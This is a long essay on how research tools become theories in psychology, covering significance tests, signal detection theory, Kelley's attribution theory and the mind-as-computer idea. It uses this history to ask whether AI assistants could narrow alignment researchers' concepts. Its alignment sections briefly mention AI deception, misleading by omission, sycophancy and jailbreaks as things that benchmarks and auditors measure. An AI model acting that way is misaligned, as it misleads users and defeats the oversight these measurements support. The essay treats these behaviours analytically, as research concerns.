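# How researchers' tools become their theories, and what this means for AI-assisted alignment research

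## What it means for a research tool to become a theory

Between about 1940 and 1955, experimental psychologists in the United States adopted significance tests, statistical procedures for judging whether a pattern in the data is too strong to attribute to chance. A couple of decades later, some psychologists were describing the mind as running such tests itself. In 1974 Richard Gregory, who studied perception, proposed that what people see tends to stay stable because a rival interpretation has to exceed "something akin to statistical significance" before it can replace the current one. No one had found a significance test in the brain, but psychologists already used the tests to choose between hypotheses, which made it easy to imagine the mind choosing between hypotheses in the same way. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer collected many such cases in *From Tools to Theories* (1991).

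Something similar could happen in research on artificial intelligence. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. Their work relies on concepts that nobody has precisely defined, including agency (whether a system has goals it acts on), values and deception. Researchers study these concepts with formal models, benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and, increasingly, other AI systems. Their ideas of agency, values and deception may already be coming to resemble those tools.

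Three claims are easy to confuse: that a tool shaped a theory, that the theory is wrong, and that AI assistants, rather than formal methods people chose for themselves, did the shaping. The history of psychology offers good evidence that tools shape theories. Whether the resulting theories were wrong is disputed case by case, and AI assistants played no part in shaping them.

### Gigerenzer's thesis

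Gigerenzer calls the pattern the tools-to-theories heuristic and makes two claims about it. The first is that scientific tools, meaning methods as well as instruments, "suggest new theoretical metaphors and theoretical concepts once they are entrenched in scientific practice". The second is that familiarity with the tools within a scientific community "lays the foundation for the general acceptance" of the concepts and metaphors they inspired. Gigerenzer (2020) later put the second claim a little more weakly in *How to Explain Behavior?*, where he says a community is more likely to accept such ideas if its members also use the tools.

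The part about acceptance is easier for a historian to check. If it is right, someone who proposes the analogy before colleagues have learned the tool should fail to persuade them, however good the analogy is.

Gigerenzer uses "tool" to mean anything scientists use to evaluate theories, including clocks and other measuring instruments, statistical methods, and even standards such as logical consistency. A tool can become a theory without scientists understanding it deeply. In *Tools=Theories=Data?*, Gigerenzer and Sturm (2011) emphasize practical familiarity, since a scientist who knows how to apply a method to data can start comparing other systems with it. The theory then reflects how people use the tool, which may be only one of several uses its mathematics would allow. Gigerenzer and Sturm leave open how the comparison first occurs to someone, which they regard as an extremely difficult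 question.

The thesis cuts across a distinction that philosophers of science have long relied on. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach separated the context of discovery, in which a scientist comes to have an idea, from the context of justification, in which the idea's credibility is assessed. Karl Popper thought discovery irrelevant to the logical analysis of scientific knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, nineteenth-century writers were already distinguishing the generation of new knowledge from its validation. If the two are separate, a statistical test belongs wholly to justification, because nobody needs it until there is a theory to test. Gigerenzer replies that the tools used to test theories also supply ideas for them, and so "straddle the line" (*Discovery in Cognitive Psychology*, 1992).

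Gigerenzer and Sturm give a more careful account, which keeps much of the division. Whether a claim is justified and how people came to accept it remain different questions. They even prefer to speak of the "generation" of theories, since "discovery" implies that the theory succeeded. But they reject the assumption that a critic can judge a claim well while knowing nothing of its origin. A metaphor brings out some features of a thing and hides others, and the more successful the metaphor, the easier it is to forget the hidden ones. Freud compared memory to a child's writing pad on which the top sheet wipes clean while the wax underneath keeps a trace. He also noticed that the pad, unlike memory, cannot bring the old text back by itself, so a critic who knows that a theory of memory began with the pad knows to ask about recall.

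In 1991 Gigerenzer applied the heuristic only to a group of cognitive theories that followed the "cognitive revolution" of the 1960s, when psychologists went back to explaining behaviour by mental processes. He thought it might apply more widely, and by 2020 he was including personality research, where factor analysis (a method for reducing many test scores to a few dimensions) inspired the idea that personality consists of a few factors. He also mentions finance theory as a more controversial case.

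Many tools never became theories. Gigerenzer and Sturm mention the slips of white paper that demonstrated the eye's blind spot at the Paris Academy in the seventeenth century, the weights that early experimenters asked people to compare, and modern brain scanners. These cases deserve more attention than they get. The well-known cases are well known because the tool did become a theory, and nobody can say how likely the next tool is to become one without also counting those that researchers used for decades and that never did.

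### Four ideas that are easy to confuse with it

Theory-laden observation is the most closely related idea. A thermometer reading is evidence of a fever only if certain theoretical claims about thermometers are true, and philosophers since Norwood Hanson in the 1950s have made the same point about seeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) points out that this dependence on theory need not do harm when the assumptions are correct. In theory-laden observation, theory influences evidence, whereas Gigerenzer describes how the tools for handling evidence influence theory.

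In 1964 the philosopher Abraham Kaplan gave the name "law of the instrument" to a habit he saw in behavioural science: give a small boy a hammer and he will find that everything needs pounding. Two years later the psychologist Abraham Maslow published the version in which everything is treated as a nail. Both were describing how tools influence which problems people take on and how they go about them. The psychologists went further when they concluded, roughly, that the mind was itself a version of their tool.

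A drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there is looking in the wrong place, but he still knows what keys are. A researcher whose concept has shifted would mistake something else under the lamp for the keys.

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a pattern observed in statistics tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). Suppose developers train an AI system hard on a score used as a proxy for honesty. The score goes up, but honesty may not. Sometimes the two agree well under light pressure and diverge, with little warning, under heavy pressure. Researchers can in principle notice this as long as they distinguish honesty from the score. If they come to mean the score when they say "honesty", they no longer have two things to compare. This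 shift in meaning can occur alongside the failure Goodhart described, and would make that failure harder to see.

### Signs that a tool shaped a theory

Gigerenzer's historical argument rests on four kinds of evidence: the tool came first, its features reappear in the theory, the data changed to fit it, and researchers stopped asking older questions. He doesn't present these as a checklist, but one can look for the same signs in other cases.

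To show that a tool became a theory, one must at least show that the tool came first. This means that it was already routine among the people who proposed and accepted the theory, not just that it existed. Statisticians, for example, had significance tests long before psychologists cared about them.

When features of a tool reappear in a theory, they are stronger evidence that the theory came from the tool if they reflect researchers' habits rather than the tool's mathematics. Early nineteenth-century astronomers trusted their theory and used significance tests to throw out suspicious observations. Psychologists took their data as given and used similar tests to reject hypotheses. When psychologists modelled the mind on these tests, they described a mind that also took its data as given, although the formulas don't require this.

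Gigerenzer's example of a new kind of data is studies in which people state a probability as a number. A 1951 review of research on thinking included no such judgments, but after the psychologist Ward Edwards's work in the 1960s they became the standard material of research on inductive reasoning. Meanwhile, "restructuring" and "insight", older terms for the way a problem can suddenly look different, disappeared from theories of cognition. Such disappearances need careful interpretation, because scientists also abandon questions they have answered or found confused. They are stronger evidence of a tool's influence if researchers dropped the questions because the new tool gave them no way to ask them.

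Each of the four signs can appear even if the tool didn't shape the theory. Nearly every modern theory comes after some tool, new data may just be better data, and the theory may share a feature with the tool because the world has that feature too. All four together are harder to explain without the tool's influence, but they still don't show whether the theory is true. Gigerenzer writes that a theory originating in a tool is not "ipso facto a bad theory", and adds that good ideas are scarce and we should be grateful for them wherever they come from.

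The philosopher David Papineau asked how scientists could be tracking the truth if institutional changes can persuade them to believe a theory. He answered that the theory's acceptance may have required good experimental support as well as the spread of the tool. Gigerenzer and Sturm find this too simple, because some of that support was possible only once researchers had assumed that the theory was correct. They describe a possible circle, in which a tool inspires a theory and also favours the kind of data that researchers then use to test that theory.

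Atomic theory is their example of a theory with non-circular support. Chemists found that substances react in fixed numerical proportions, the structure of solids ruled out continuous matter, and Avogadro's number made it possible to count the particles in a substance. These findings were independent, so it would be strange for them to agree by accident. A theory that came from a tool can gain the same kind of support, but that support has to come from something other than the tool.

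### What alignment researchers do, and what AI systems do for them

In *Our priority research areas*, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which funds alignment research, divides the problem into preventing AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even when the systems may attempt them, and designing systems that do not attempt them. Both require someone to establish what a system is trying to do, which is hard to measure. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, calls measuring success in alignment research "enormously challenging". Researchers make do with benchmarks and with automated auditing tools such as Petri, which quantify common failures: deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (users getting a model to drop its safeguards).

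AI systems now do a good deal of the work in alignment research. Language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, write and run the code for experiments and grade the answers or conduct of other models. They label data, for instance by sorting conversations into honest and dishonest ones for later training, and describe in plain words what the numbers inside a neural network seem to represent. They also propose methods. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, copies of Claude acted as automated alignment researchers, working with little human direction to find ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weak one.

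An AI judge is a tool in Gigerenzer's sense, since researchers use it to evaluate claims. A coding assistant fits less neatly, because it doesn't evaluate claims by itself, though it does change which experiments are practical to run. AI tools also differ from the statistics of the 1950s in two ways. First, an AI system can both propose an idea and grade the result, so it falls on both sides of Reichenbach's division between discovery and justification. Significance tests didn't propose hypotheses, and a psychologist had to think of the analogy. Second, the tool and the object of study are often the same kind of thing in alignment research. If a theory of language models resembles the language model that helped to test it, the resemblance may be an artefact or it may be accurate. Finding a tool's features in a theory is therefore weaker evidence that the theory came from the tool than it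 was in psychology.

### The chain behind the risk

For AI assistance to distort the concepts of alignment research, four things have to happen in turn. Deception serves as an illustration.

The worry applies to AI-assisted alignment research only if AI systems handle some framings of a problem better than others. This is plausible for deception. A model can quickly check a single false statement against a known answer. It is much harder to score a system that misleads someone over weeks of work without saying anything false, through what it mentions and what it omits.

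Researchers must then come to prefer the framings that AI systems handle well. They have reason to, because these framings produce results sooner and colleagues with the same assistants can repeat the results. But researchers also choose problems because they matter or because a funder asks for them, and some convenient framings were popular before any AI system could help. To attribute the preference to AI assistants, one would have to show that researchers' preferences shifted towards what the assistants do well after the assistants arrived.

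Next, the concept itself must change. Researchers begin to treat the test as what deception is, and no longer see misleading someone by omission as a case the test missed. Using a narrow test is ordinary science as long as researchers remember that it is narrow. An operational definition, which defines a concept by the procedure that measures it, can be useful for a single experiment.

Finally, the narrow concept must go uncorrected. Correction could come from a failure in actual use that the concept cannot describe, from researchers who use different tools, or from cases where the right answer is known independently. It is less likely when the same AI system, or several similar ones, helps write the test, produce the data and grade the outcome, because this is the circle Gigerenzer and Sturm describe, with fewer people involved. They know of no general procedure for escaping it, but they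 advise studying the historical cases and keeping scientists aware of the danger.

Evidence for one link is not evidence for the others, and the whole chain is less likely to hold than it feels. Someone who gives each of the four links a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together only about a 24 per cent chance.

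## Statistical tests as a model of the mind

Psychologists were slow to adopt significance tests. John Arbuthnot used something like one in 1710 to argue for the existence of God, William Gosset published the t test in 1908, and the statistician Ronald Fisher's methods were available from the 1920s. Once experimental psychologists took an interest, the tests spread quickly. By the early 1950s, half the psychology departments at leading American universities taught Fisher's methods and required graduate students to learn inferential statistics, which is used to draw conclusions from samples. By 1955, more than 80 per cent of the experimental articles in leading journals used inferential statistics to justify their conclusions, according to a count that Gigerenzer cites. Editors of major journals required significance tests and treated the level of significance as a measure of an article's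 quality.

Psychologists were learning two methods at once, though few textbook authors mentioned it. Fisher developed his method for crop experiments. The researcher tests a single "null" hypothesis, usually that a treatment has no effect, and rejects it if the results would be very improbable under that hypothesis. Otherwise, the researcher draws no conclusion. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson questioned why anyone would test only one hypothesis. In their method, the researcher specifies two hypotheses and chooses between them. The researcher can then announce an effect that isn't there (a Type I error) or miss one that is (a Type II error), and has to decide how to trade one error off against the other. Fisher objected strongly to this approach, and the two sides never agreed. Xiong and Proctor (2018), in *Information Processing*, describe the usual practice in psychology as a hybrid in which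 psychologists mostly followed Fisher's habits. For instance, psychologists seldom worried about how likely an experiment was to miss a real effect.

### Signal detection

For more than a century, psychologists had explained why people fail to notice faint sounds by supposing that a person hears a sound if its effect on the nervous system exceeds a fixed threshold, and otherwise doesn't. They gave the same explanation for why people fail to notice small differences. Edward Titchener, who thought these difference thresholds were the elements of the mind, counted about 44,000 of them.

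In 1954 Wilson Tanner and John Swets proposed a theory without fixed thresholds. In one kind of experiment, a listener hears a burst of noise on every trial, and on half the trials the experimenter hides a faint tone in it. The listener answers yes or no to whether the tone was there. Because both the noise and the nervous system fluctuate, the same tone produces a stronger sensation on some trials than on others, and noise alone sometimes produces a sensation as strong as the tone does. A plot of how often each strength of sensation occurs would show two overlapping bell curves, one for noise alone and one for noise plus tone, with the second further up the scale. The listener has to pick a cut-off, called the criterion, and answer yes whenever the sensation exceeds it.

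This is Neyman and Pearson's method with a listener in place of the statistician. The two hypotheses are "noise alone" and "noise plus tone", a false alarm is a Type I error, and a miss is a Type II error. The best criterion depends on how common tones are and how much each error costs. For a sensation of strength x, the likelihood ratio L(x) compares how probable x is with a tone and without one. A listener who wants to be right as often as possible should answer yes when

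L(x) > P(noise alone) / P(tone present)

so if tones are rare, only a strong sensation justifies a yes. A listener who loses money for false alarms should be stricter still.

Tanner (1961), in *Physiological Implications of Psychophysical Data*, was open about where the model came from, describing it as "the general model of testing statistical hypotheses". He drew the ideal listener as a box that computes the likelihood ratio, followed by a box that compares it with the criterion. According to Gigerenzer, Tanner's unpublished flow charts included a little statistician working inside the brain.

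The theory lets researchers separate how well someone hears from how willing they are to say yes. They measure the first with a number called d′ (pronounced "dee prime"), the distance between the two bell curves in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose a listener reports 84 per cent of the tones and also says yes on 16 per cent of the trials with noise alone. The z values are about 1 and −1, so d′ is about 2. The next day the experimenter starts charging her for false alarms and she becomes more cautious. She now reports 69 per cent of the tones and gives false alarms on 7 per cent of the other trials. The z values are about 0.5 and −1.5, and d′ is still about 2. Her hearing hasn't changed. A researcher who recorded only hits would think that it had become much worse, and even the overall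 percentage of correct answers would mislead a little. It would mislead a lot if she became too ready to say yes:

| Listener's criterion | Hits | False alarms | Correct answers overall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 98% | 50% | 74% | 2 |
| Middle | 84% | 16% | 84% | 2 |
| Strict | 69% | 7% | 81% | 2 |

The same ambiguity arises outside the laboratory. People who watch a screen for rare events tend to catch fewer of them over time, either because they become worse at telling the events from the background or because they become more reluctant to report them. *Beyond detection rate* applies signal detection theory to this decline.

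To use the theory, psychologists needed false-alarm rates as well as hit rates, but earlier researchers had usually counted only correct and incorrect answers. Tanner and Swets admitted that their theory seemed "inconsistent with the large quantity of existing data" and criticised the form of the data. Psychologists then began to collect both rates and to ask what makes people shift their criterion, a question that makes no sense if the threshold is fixed. So the data changed to fit the theory, which is one sign that a tool shaped the theory.

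### Radar, and why the theory lasted

Other accounts of the origin of signal detection theory differ. Acoustics Today (2021) traces the theory to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers about ideal signal detectors and Tanner applied their ideas to the senses. *John Swets*, from the Association for Psychological Science, credits Swets with borrowing the idea from Second World War radar experts. *Statistical decision theory* (Ashby and Wenger, 2023) traces the words "hit", "miss" and "false alarm" to the wartime problem of deciding whether to drop a depth charge on a possible enemy submarine.

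If they are right, Tanner and Swets didn't need a psychology department's statistics course to think of the theory. It still descends from Neyman and Pearson's work, because the engineers were using statistical decision theory too. But Tanner and Swets got the tool from engineering, and they published in 1954, just before statistics had fully taken over psychology (Gigerenzer roughly dates this to 1955). The theory also concerns balancing two kinds of error, which psychologists rarely did in their own work. Jessica Witt, who much later applied signal detection theory to significance tests themselves, was still urging researchers to consider misses as well as false alarms. A theory copied from the way psychologists actually used their tests would have had little to do with misses.

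This is less of a problem for Gigerenzer's claim about acceptance, because a psychologist who had taken a course on hypothesis testing could follow the new theory easily, wherever Tanner had found it. It would help to know whether psychologists with more statistical training adopted the theory sooner than others.

Psychologists also had good reasons to adopt signal detection theory. Ashby and Wenger quote William Estes, who in 2002 called it "the most towering achievement" of basic psychological research in half a century. The theory has two adjustable numbers, so it can match any single pair of hit and false-alarm rates exactly. To test it, researchers make a listener stricter or laxer over several sessions by changing the rewards and penalties, then plot hits against false alarms. Signal detection theory predicts that the points will lie on a bowed curve, and they generally do. An older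 theory, in which noise alone never crosses the threshold and people guess when nothing crosses it, predicts a straight line. Ashby and Wenger add that in thousands of applications, changing the strength of the signal has mostly changed d′, and changing the rewards has mostly moved the criterion, as the theory implies.

Signal detection theory also works for mice. *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold* reports that the theory's estimates of the faintest light mice can see did not depend on how ready the mice were to respond, whereas estimates from the older threshold theory did. According to *Signal detection in animal psychoacoustics*, signal detection theory's assumptions generally hold, but d′ can change with the design of the task, for example with the number of intervals in which the signal might occur.

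Psychologists collected false-alarm rates because the theory gave them a reason to, the kind of arrangement that made Gigerenzer and Sturm worry about circularity. But the results could have contradicted the theory. The points could have fallen on a straight line, or the rewards could have changed d′ as much as signal strength did. Data that researchers collect because of a theory can still strongly support it if the theory could have failed to predict them.

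None of this shows that the brain calculates likelihood ratios. Nickles (2019), in *The crowbar model of method and its implications*, suggests an "as if" reading of such theories. Biologists use game theory to describe how animals choose mates without supposing that the animals do game theory. Finding out how the animals actually choose takes a lot of further work. Similarly, a psychologist can say that people detect tones roughly as a Neyman-Pearson statistician would.

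Tanner was careful about this himself. The ideal listener knows the tone's frequency, phase, loudness, starting time and duration exactly. Human listeners do worse, and Tanner attributed part of the shortfall to imperfect memory for these properties. He first hoped to describe a listener's memory with a single number, but the results cut across the theoretical curves instead of following one. He and his colleagues then added a continuous tone of the same frequency and phase to the noise, so listeners no longer had to remember either one. Performance now rose with signal strength at a rate that matched one of the theoretical curves, although its overall level still didn't match. This seems a fair way to test a concept that came out of a tool. Even so, Tanner warned physiologists that "the concept of memory arises from the model, not the data", and that infinitely many other models would fit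 the same data equally well.

### Kelley's ordinary statistician

In 1967 the social psychologist Harold Kelley made a looser comparison. He proposed that people work out the causes of things by analysis of variance (ANOVA), a technique of Fisher's that about 70 per cent of experimental articles in psychology already used. Suppose a farmer tries several fertilisers on several kinds of wheat. ANOVA divides the variation in yield into shares for the fertiliser, the kind of wheat, particular combinations of the two, and chance. If the fertiliser's share is large compared with the share for chance, the farmer concludes that the fertiliser makes a difference.

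Suppose Anna praises a film and a friend wonders why. On Kelley's account, the friend considers whether other people praise the film, whether Anna praises most films, and whether she praised this one on other occasions. If everyone likes it and Anna is usually hard to please, the praise varies with the film, and the friend concludes that the film is good. If nobody else likes it and Anna likes everything, the friend attributes the praise to Anna.

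Psychologists accepted the theory quickly and cited it more than 900 times within a decade. Much of the later debate was about which statistical methods people reason with. Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, for example, proposed in 1975 that people follow Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, rather than Fisher's methods.

ANOVA needs repeated observations, so researchers who tested Kelley's theory gave people information about how often things happened. Earlier research on how people understand causes had not relied on such information. Albert Michotte had shown people moving dots and found that under the right conditions they saw one dot push, launch or chase another. He thought that people perceive such causes directly rather than infer them. Jean Piaget had distinguished 17 kinds of causality in children's thinking. Kelley's theory has only one, the kind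 that an experimenter looks for by comparing conditions.

Gigerenzer treats these differences as signs of the tool's influence, and in Michotte's case he seems to be right. When one dot strikes another once, there is nothing to count, and Kelley's theory doesn't address why the collision looks like a push. But Kelley was a social psychologist and Michotte studied perception, so some of the apparent break may just be two groups of researchers using the word "cause" for different problems.

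The tool's influence is easier to see here than in signal detection, since Kelley adopted the technique his colleagues used every day, along with their habit of trusting the data and doubting the hypothesis. The evidence that he was right is weaker. If researchers give people frequencies and they use them sensibly, this shows that people can reason from frequencies, but not that they look for frequencies when a friend praises a film. Nickles thinks researchers accept such theories too easily because the theories are projections of what they already do, and that these theories badly need independent confirmation. He sees some value in the heuristic for generating candidate theories, and thinks it may be more plausible for theories of people than for theories of physics, since scientists are themselves people.

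### Brunswik and Thurstone

Gigerenzer tests his thesis on the years before about 1955. He looks for someone who compared the mind to a statistician too early to persuade colleagues, and for someone who had the right mathematics but didn't make the comparison. He knows of one case of each.

Egon Brunswik, at Berkeley, studied how people perceive things correctly from unreliable cues. In the late 1930s he began using correlations to measure how well perception matched the environment. In the 1940s he began describing the perceiver as an "intuitive statistician" who unconsciously calculates correlations. His method changed before his theory did, as Gigerenzer would expect. But other experimental psychologists understood the idea poorly and mostly rejected it. Correlation was the favourite tool of a rival branch of psychology, and experimenters had little respect for it. In a 1955 discussion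 of Brunswik's work, Ernest Hilgard wrote, "Correlation is an instrument of the devil". Interest in Brunswik's models picked up only in the mid-1960s, after his death.

The rejection of Brunswik's analogy is hard to interpret. Gigerenzer gives two reasons for it, that Brunswik was too early and that he chose the wrong statistic. Most experimental psychologists were using significance tests by the time of Hilgard's remark, so being too early can't explain much of it. Brunswik also took several years to state his analogy clearly, and people tend to reject unclear ideas whatever tools they use. The case of Fritz Heider gives a little support to the second reason. In 1958 he suggested that people reason about causes by something like factor analysis, another technique from the rival branch. American experimenters ignored the suggestion. Nine years later they welcomed the theory of Kelley, who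 credited Heider as his inspiration but used ANOVA.

The other test concerns Louis Thurstone, who in 1927 published a model of how people judge which of two stimuli is greater. Researchers have since used it to measure preferences as well. The model has the same pair of overlapping bell curves as signal detection theory and is formally equivalent to it. *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering* (Wichchukit and O'Mahony, 2010) explains that food scientists, who use signal detection theory to find out whether tasters can tell similar products apart, usually call it "Thurstonian modeling". Yet Thurstone never described a mind that sets a criterion or weighs the costs of errors. Reviewing the model fifty years later, Duncan Luce found it hard to believe that Thurstone had shown no awareness of so small a step. Gigerenzer attributes this to Thurstone's use of probability for what the experimenter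 didn't know or couldn't control, whereas signal detection theory uses it for uncertainty in the mind itself.

A simpler explanation may be that Thurstone did not overlook anything his experiments required. His subjects compared two things and picked whichever seemed greater, so they did not need a criterion. People need one when they face a single stimulus and have to say yes or no, as the radar operator did. Link (1994), in *Rediscovering the Past*, traces the idea of applying the bell curve to human discrimination back to Gustav Fechner, the nineteenth-century founder of the field, and treats the listener's bias towards yes or no as a later embellishment.

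Two cases, or three with Heider, are a weak test of Gigerenzer's claim, and he knew how each had ended before he used it as a test. Psychology had also changed in other ways between Brunswik's proposal and the 1960s. Xiong and Proctor list three influences that reshaped it in this period: statistics, cybernetics (the study of control by feedback) and information theory (the mathematics of communication). A psychologist in 1965 was probably readier than one in 1943 to accept almost any mathematical account of the mind. The cases fit Gigerenzer's claim, but they can't separate the effect of familiar statistical tests from that of everything else psychologists were learning.

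### The cab problem

Gigerenzer also thinks psychologists carried over assumptions that came from their textbooks, not from statistics itself. His main example is a puzzle Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1980. A cab causes a hit-and-run accident at night. In this city, 85 per cent of the cabs are Green and 15 per cent are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue. The court tests the witness under similar conditions, with equal numbers of Blue and Green cabs, and he identifies 80 per cent of them correctly. How likely is it that the cab was Blue?

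Tversky and Kahneman used Bayes' rule. Out of 100 cabs, 15 are Blue, and the witness would correctly call 12 of these Blue. The other 85 are Green, and he would mistakenly call 17 of these Blue. So when he says "Blue" he is right 12 times out of 29:

(0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 0.41

The median answer was 0.80. Tversky and Kahneman called this an error and said people had neglected the base rates, or how common each kind of cab is.

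Other statistical treatments give other answers. The philosopher Isaac Levi pointed out in 1983 that one could reasonably start by treating Blue and Green as equally likely, since each company's share of the city's cabs may not match its share of the cabs that cause accidents at night. The result is then 0.80.

Signal detection theory raises a further difficulty. Half the cabs in the court's test were Blue, but most cabs on the street are Green. A witness who knows this and wants to be right as often as possible should set a stricter criterion, meaning that he needs stronger evidence before he says "Blue". With the same eyesight, he would then recognise only about 43 per cent of the Blue cabs but would mistake only about 3 per cent of the Green ones. If he said "Blue", the probability that the cab was Blue would be about 0.7. According to Gigerenzer, different assumptions about how the witness's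 criterion shifts give answers anywhere from 0.28 to 0.82. He concludes that it makes little sense to explain people's answers as departures from 0.41.

Tversky and Kahneman never gave up that figure, and there are good arguments on their side. Levi's solution ignores the puzzle's only information about how common each kind of cab is. People also probably didn't reason their way to his answer of 0.80, because that is the witness's accuracy, the number someone would give if they ignored everything else.

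Both explanations predict 0.80 in the cab problem, but changing the base rate can separate them. In 1973 Kahneman and Tversky asked students to judge from short personality descriptions whether people were engineers or lawyers. They told one group that the descriptions came from a set of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another group that the numbers were the other way round. The two groups gave about the same answers, which looks very much like base-rate neglect. But base rates matter only if someone picked the descriptions at random. The students were told in just one word that the selection was random, and it wasn't. When Gigerenzer and two colleagues repeated the experiment in 1988, they had people draw the descriptions blindly from an urn. The answers were then closer to Bayes' rule than to base-rate neglect.

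Something similar happened with another of the pair's puzzles, about a woman named Linda whose description suggests that she is a feminist. Most people said she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When Klaus Fiedler asked instead how many out of 100 such women would fall into each group, the share who made this mistake fell from 77 to 27 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar drop in their own experiments but treated it as an exception. Gigerenzer can fairly say that much of the effect depended on how the pair worded the question. Tversky and Kahneman could answer that 27 per cent is still a lot of people, and that no school of statistics would excuse the mistake when the question is about numbers of women.

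Most of these researchers expected their subjects to follow Bayes' rule but tested their own hypotheses with the usual hybrid of Fisher and Neyman-Pearson, so the formula did not pass from their daily practice into their account of good reasoning. Gigerenzer claims that they instead carried over an attitude from their textbooks, that statistics gives a single correct answer and can be applied without first checking the assumptions. An attitude is much harder to trace than a formula. The researchers could also have had a more practical reason to treat 0.41 as the correct answer, since a puzzle with one correct answer is easy to score.

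## The computer as a model of the mind

Gigerenzer's other main example is the idea that the mind works like a computer program. He and Daniel Goldstein wrote a history of the idea in *Mind as Computer* (1996). The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who did as much as anyone to spread the idea, read the manuscript and wrote to them about where he agreed and disagreed. They later published extracts from his letters and emails, with their replies, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*.

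### From a factory for tables to the Logic Theorist

The English mathematician Charles Babbage modelled his design for the first digital computer on an organisation of people, more than a century before psychologists used the computer as a model of the mind. In the 1790s the French government wanted new logarithmic and trigonometric tables, and the engineer Gaspard de Prony ran the project on Adam Smith's principle of the division of labour. A handful of leading mathematicians devised the formulae, seven or eight people trained in analysis worked under them, and 70 or 80 unskilled workers did millions of additions and subtractions. Babbage saw that a machine could replace the unskilled workers. The historian Lorraine Daston quotes his remark that their calculations "may almost be termed mechanical". *Computers* (Gigerenzer, 2015) notes that he named parts of his machine the "mill" and the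 "store", after the textile industry.

Prony's project also lowered the standing of calculation, by showing that 80 unskilled workers could do it. Enlightenment philosophers had thought of intelligence as a kind of calculation, but the first intelligence tests, in the early twentieth century, left calculation out. A machine that only did arithmetic therefore didn't look much like a mind. Simon's collaborator Allen Newell never saw computers as only arithmetic machines. He said he had never used one for numerical work, and his first project with one, at the RAND Corporation, was to print symbols for the aircraft on a radar screen. Simon learned to program in the summer of 1954, and later that summer he began to think of people and computers as systems that manipulate symbols.

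With the programmer J. C. Shaw, Newell and Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic. Trying every possible sequence of steps would have taken far too long, so the program used heuristics, rules of thumb that often help. One was to compare the current expression with the goal and choose steps that reduced the difference. One of the program's proofs was more elegant than Whitehead and Russell's. Before the program ran on a computer, Newell wrote its subroutines on cards and gave them to Simon's wife and children and some graduate students, who each carried out one part.

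In a 1958 paper, Newell, Shaw and Simon presented the program to psychologists. They explained that they had built it to prove theorems, not as a theory of human behaviour, but later in the paper they offered it as an explanation of how people solve problems in logic. The paper is an unusually clear record of a tool turning into a theory. By 1972 Newell and Simon were suggesting that human thought is organised much like a production system, a kind of program made up of rules for what to do when some condition holds.

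Theories that treated the mind as a computer also adopted some features of the machines. Computers at the time did one thing after another, and Simon wrote in 1979 that "it was natural to hypothesize the same seriality in human beings". He built this into EPAM, a model of memorising in which the amount learned is roughly proportional to the time spent. In Willem Levelt's 1989 model of speaking, the components have no access to one another's internal workings, a feature taken from programming practice rather than from the computer itself. Programmers isolate subroutines because this makes them easier to read and correct, but the computer runs just as well without the isolation. Levelt's assumption is therefore stronger evidence than Simon's that the theory came from the tool, because one can't explain it by saying that minds and computers happen to work alike.

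### Slow acceptance

In the summer of 1958, twenty social scientists went to RAND to learn to simulate thinking. According to SSRC's *Simulating Cognition*, they studied existing programs and learned a programming language that Newell, Simon and Shaw had created. Ward Edwards, one of the participants, went on to study probability judgments. But many who attended Simon and Newell's workshops returned to universities whose computers were unsuitable for simulation, and not much happened for a decade.

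Gigerenzer and Goldstein looked for evidence in two places that should have taken up the idea early. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies had a computer, and its co-founder George Miller was enthusiastic about the new psychology. In an average week in 1965–66 the computer was in use for 83 hours, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. One of the centre's technical reports offered advice on getting the better of a computer "without actually ripping out its wires". By 1969 the centre had still not simulated any cognitive process. At what is now Carnegie Mellon, Simon and his colleagues had federal money for simulation from about 1961 and tried to recruit the younger psychologists. Simon recalled that most of them "felt pushed" and stayed as close to behaviourism as they dared.

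Computers became much more common in cognitive research in the 1970s. Gigerenzer and Sturm report that 15 per cent of the National Institute of Mental Health's grants for cognitive research included some money for computing in 1967, and 46 per cent did in 1975. In the 1973 volume of Carnegie Mellon's symposium on cognition, every paper by the university's researchers mentioned computer simulation. Simon estimated that the number of active researchers in the field doubled or tripled between about 1973 and 1979.

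Gigerenzer and Goldstein give personal computers much of the credit for the theory's acceptance, but the dates don't fit this very well. Apple sold its first machines in 1976 and 1977, and small computers reached psychology laboratories only towards the end of the decade. They may explain why the theory became nearly universal in the 1980s, but not why it was established at Carnegie Mellon by 1973. The broader claim, that psychologists accepted the theory after they got used to computers of some kind, fits the dates better.

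Much of the evidence for even the broader claim measures use of the tool rather than belief in the theory. The lack of simulations at Harvard is weak evidence of what people there thought about the mind, because the computer was usually broken. The grant figures are ambiguous too, because a psychologist who already believed that thinking is computation would have had a good reason to ask for a computer. Meanwhile, Miller and two colleagues published a book in 1960 with ideas so close to Newell and Simon's that Newell and Simon initially accused them of theft. The book attracted wide attention among psychologists.

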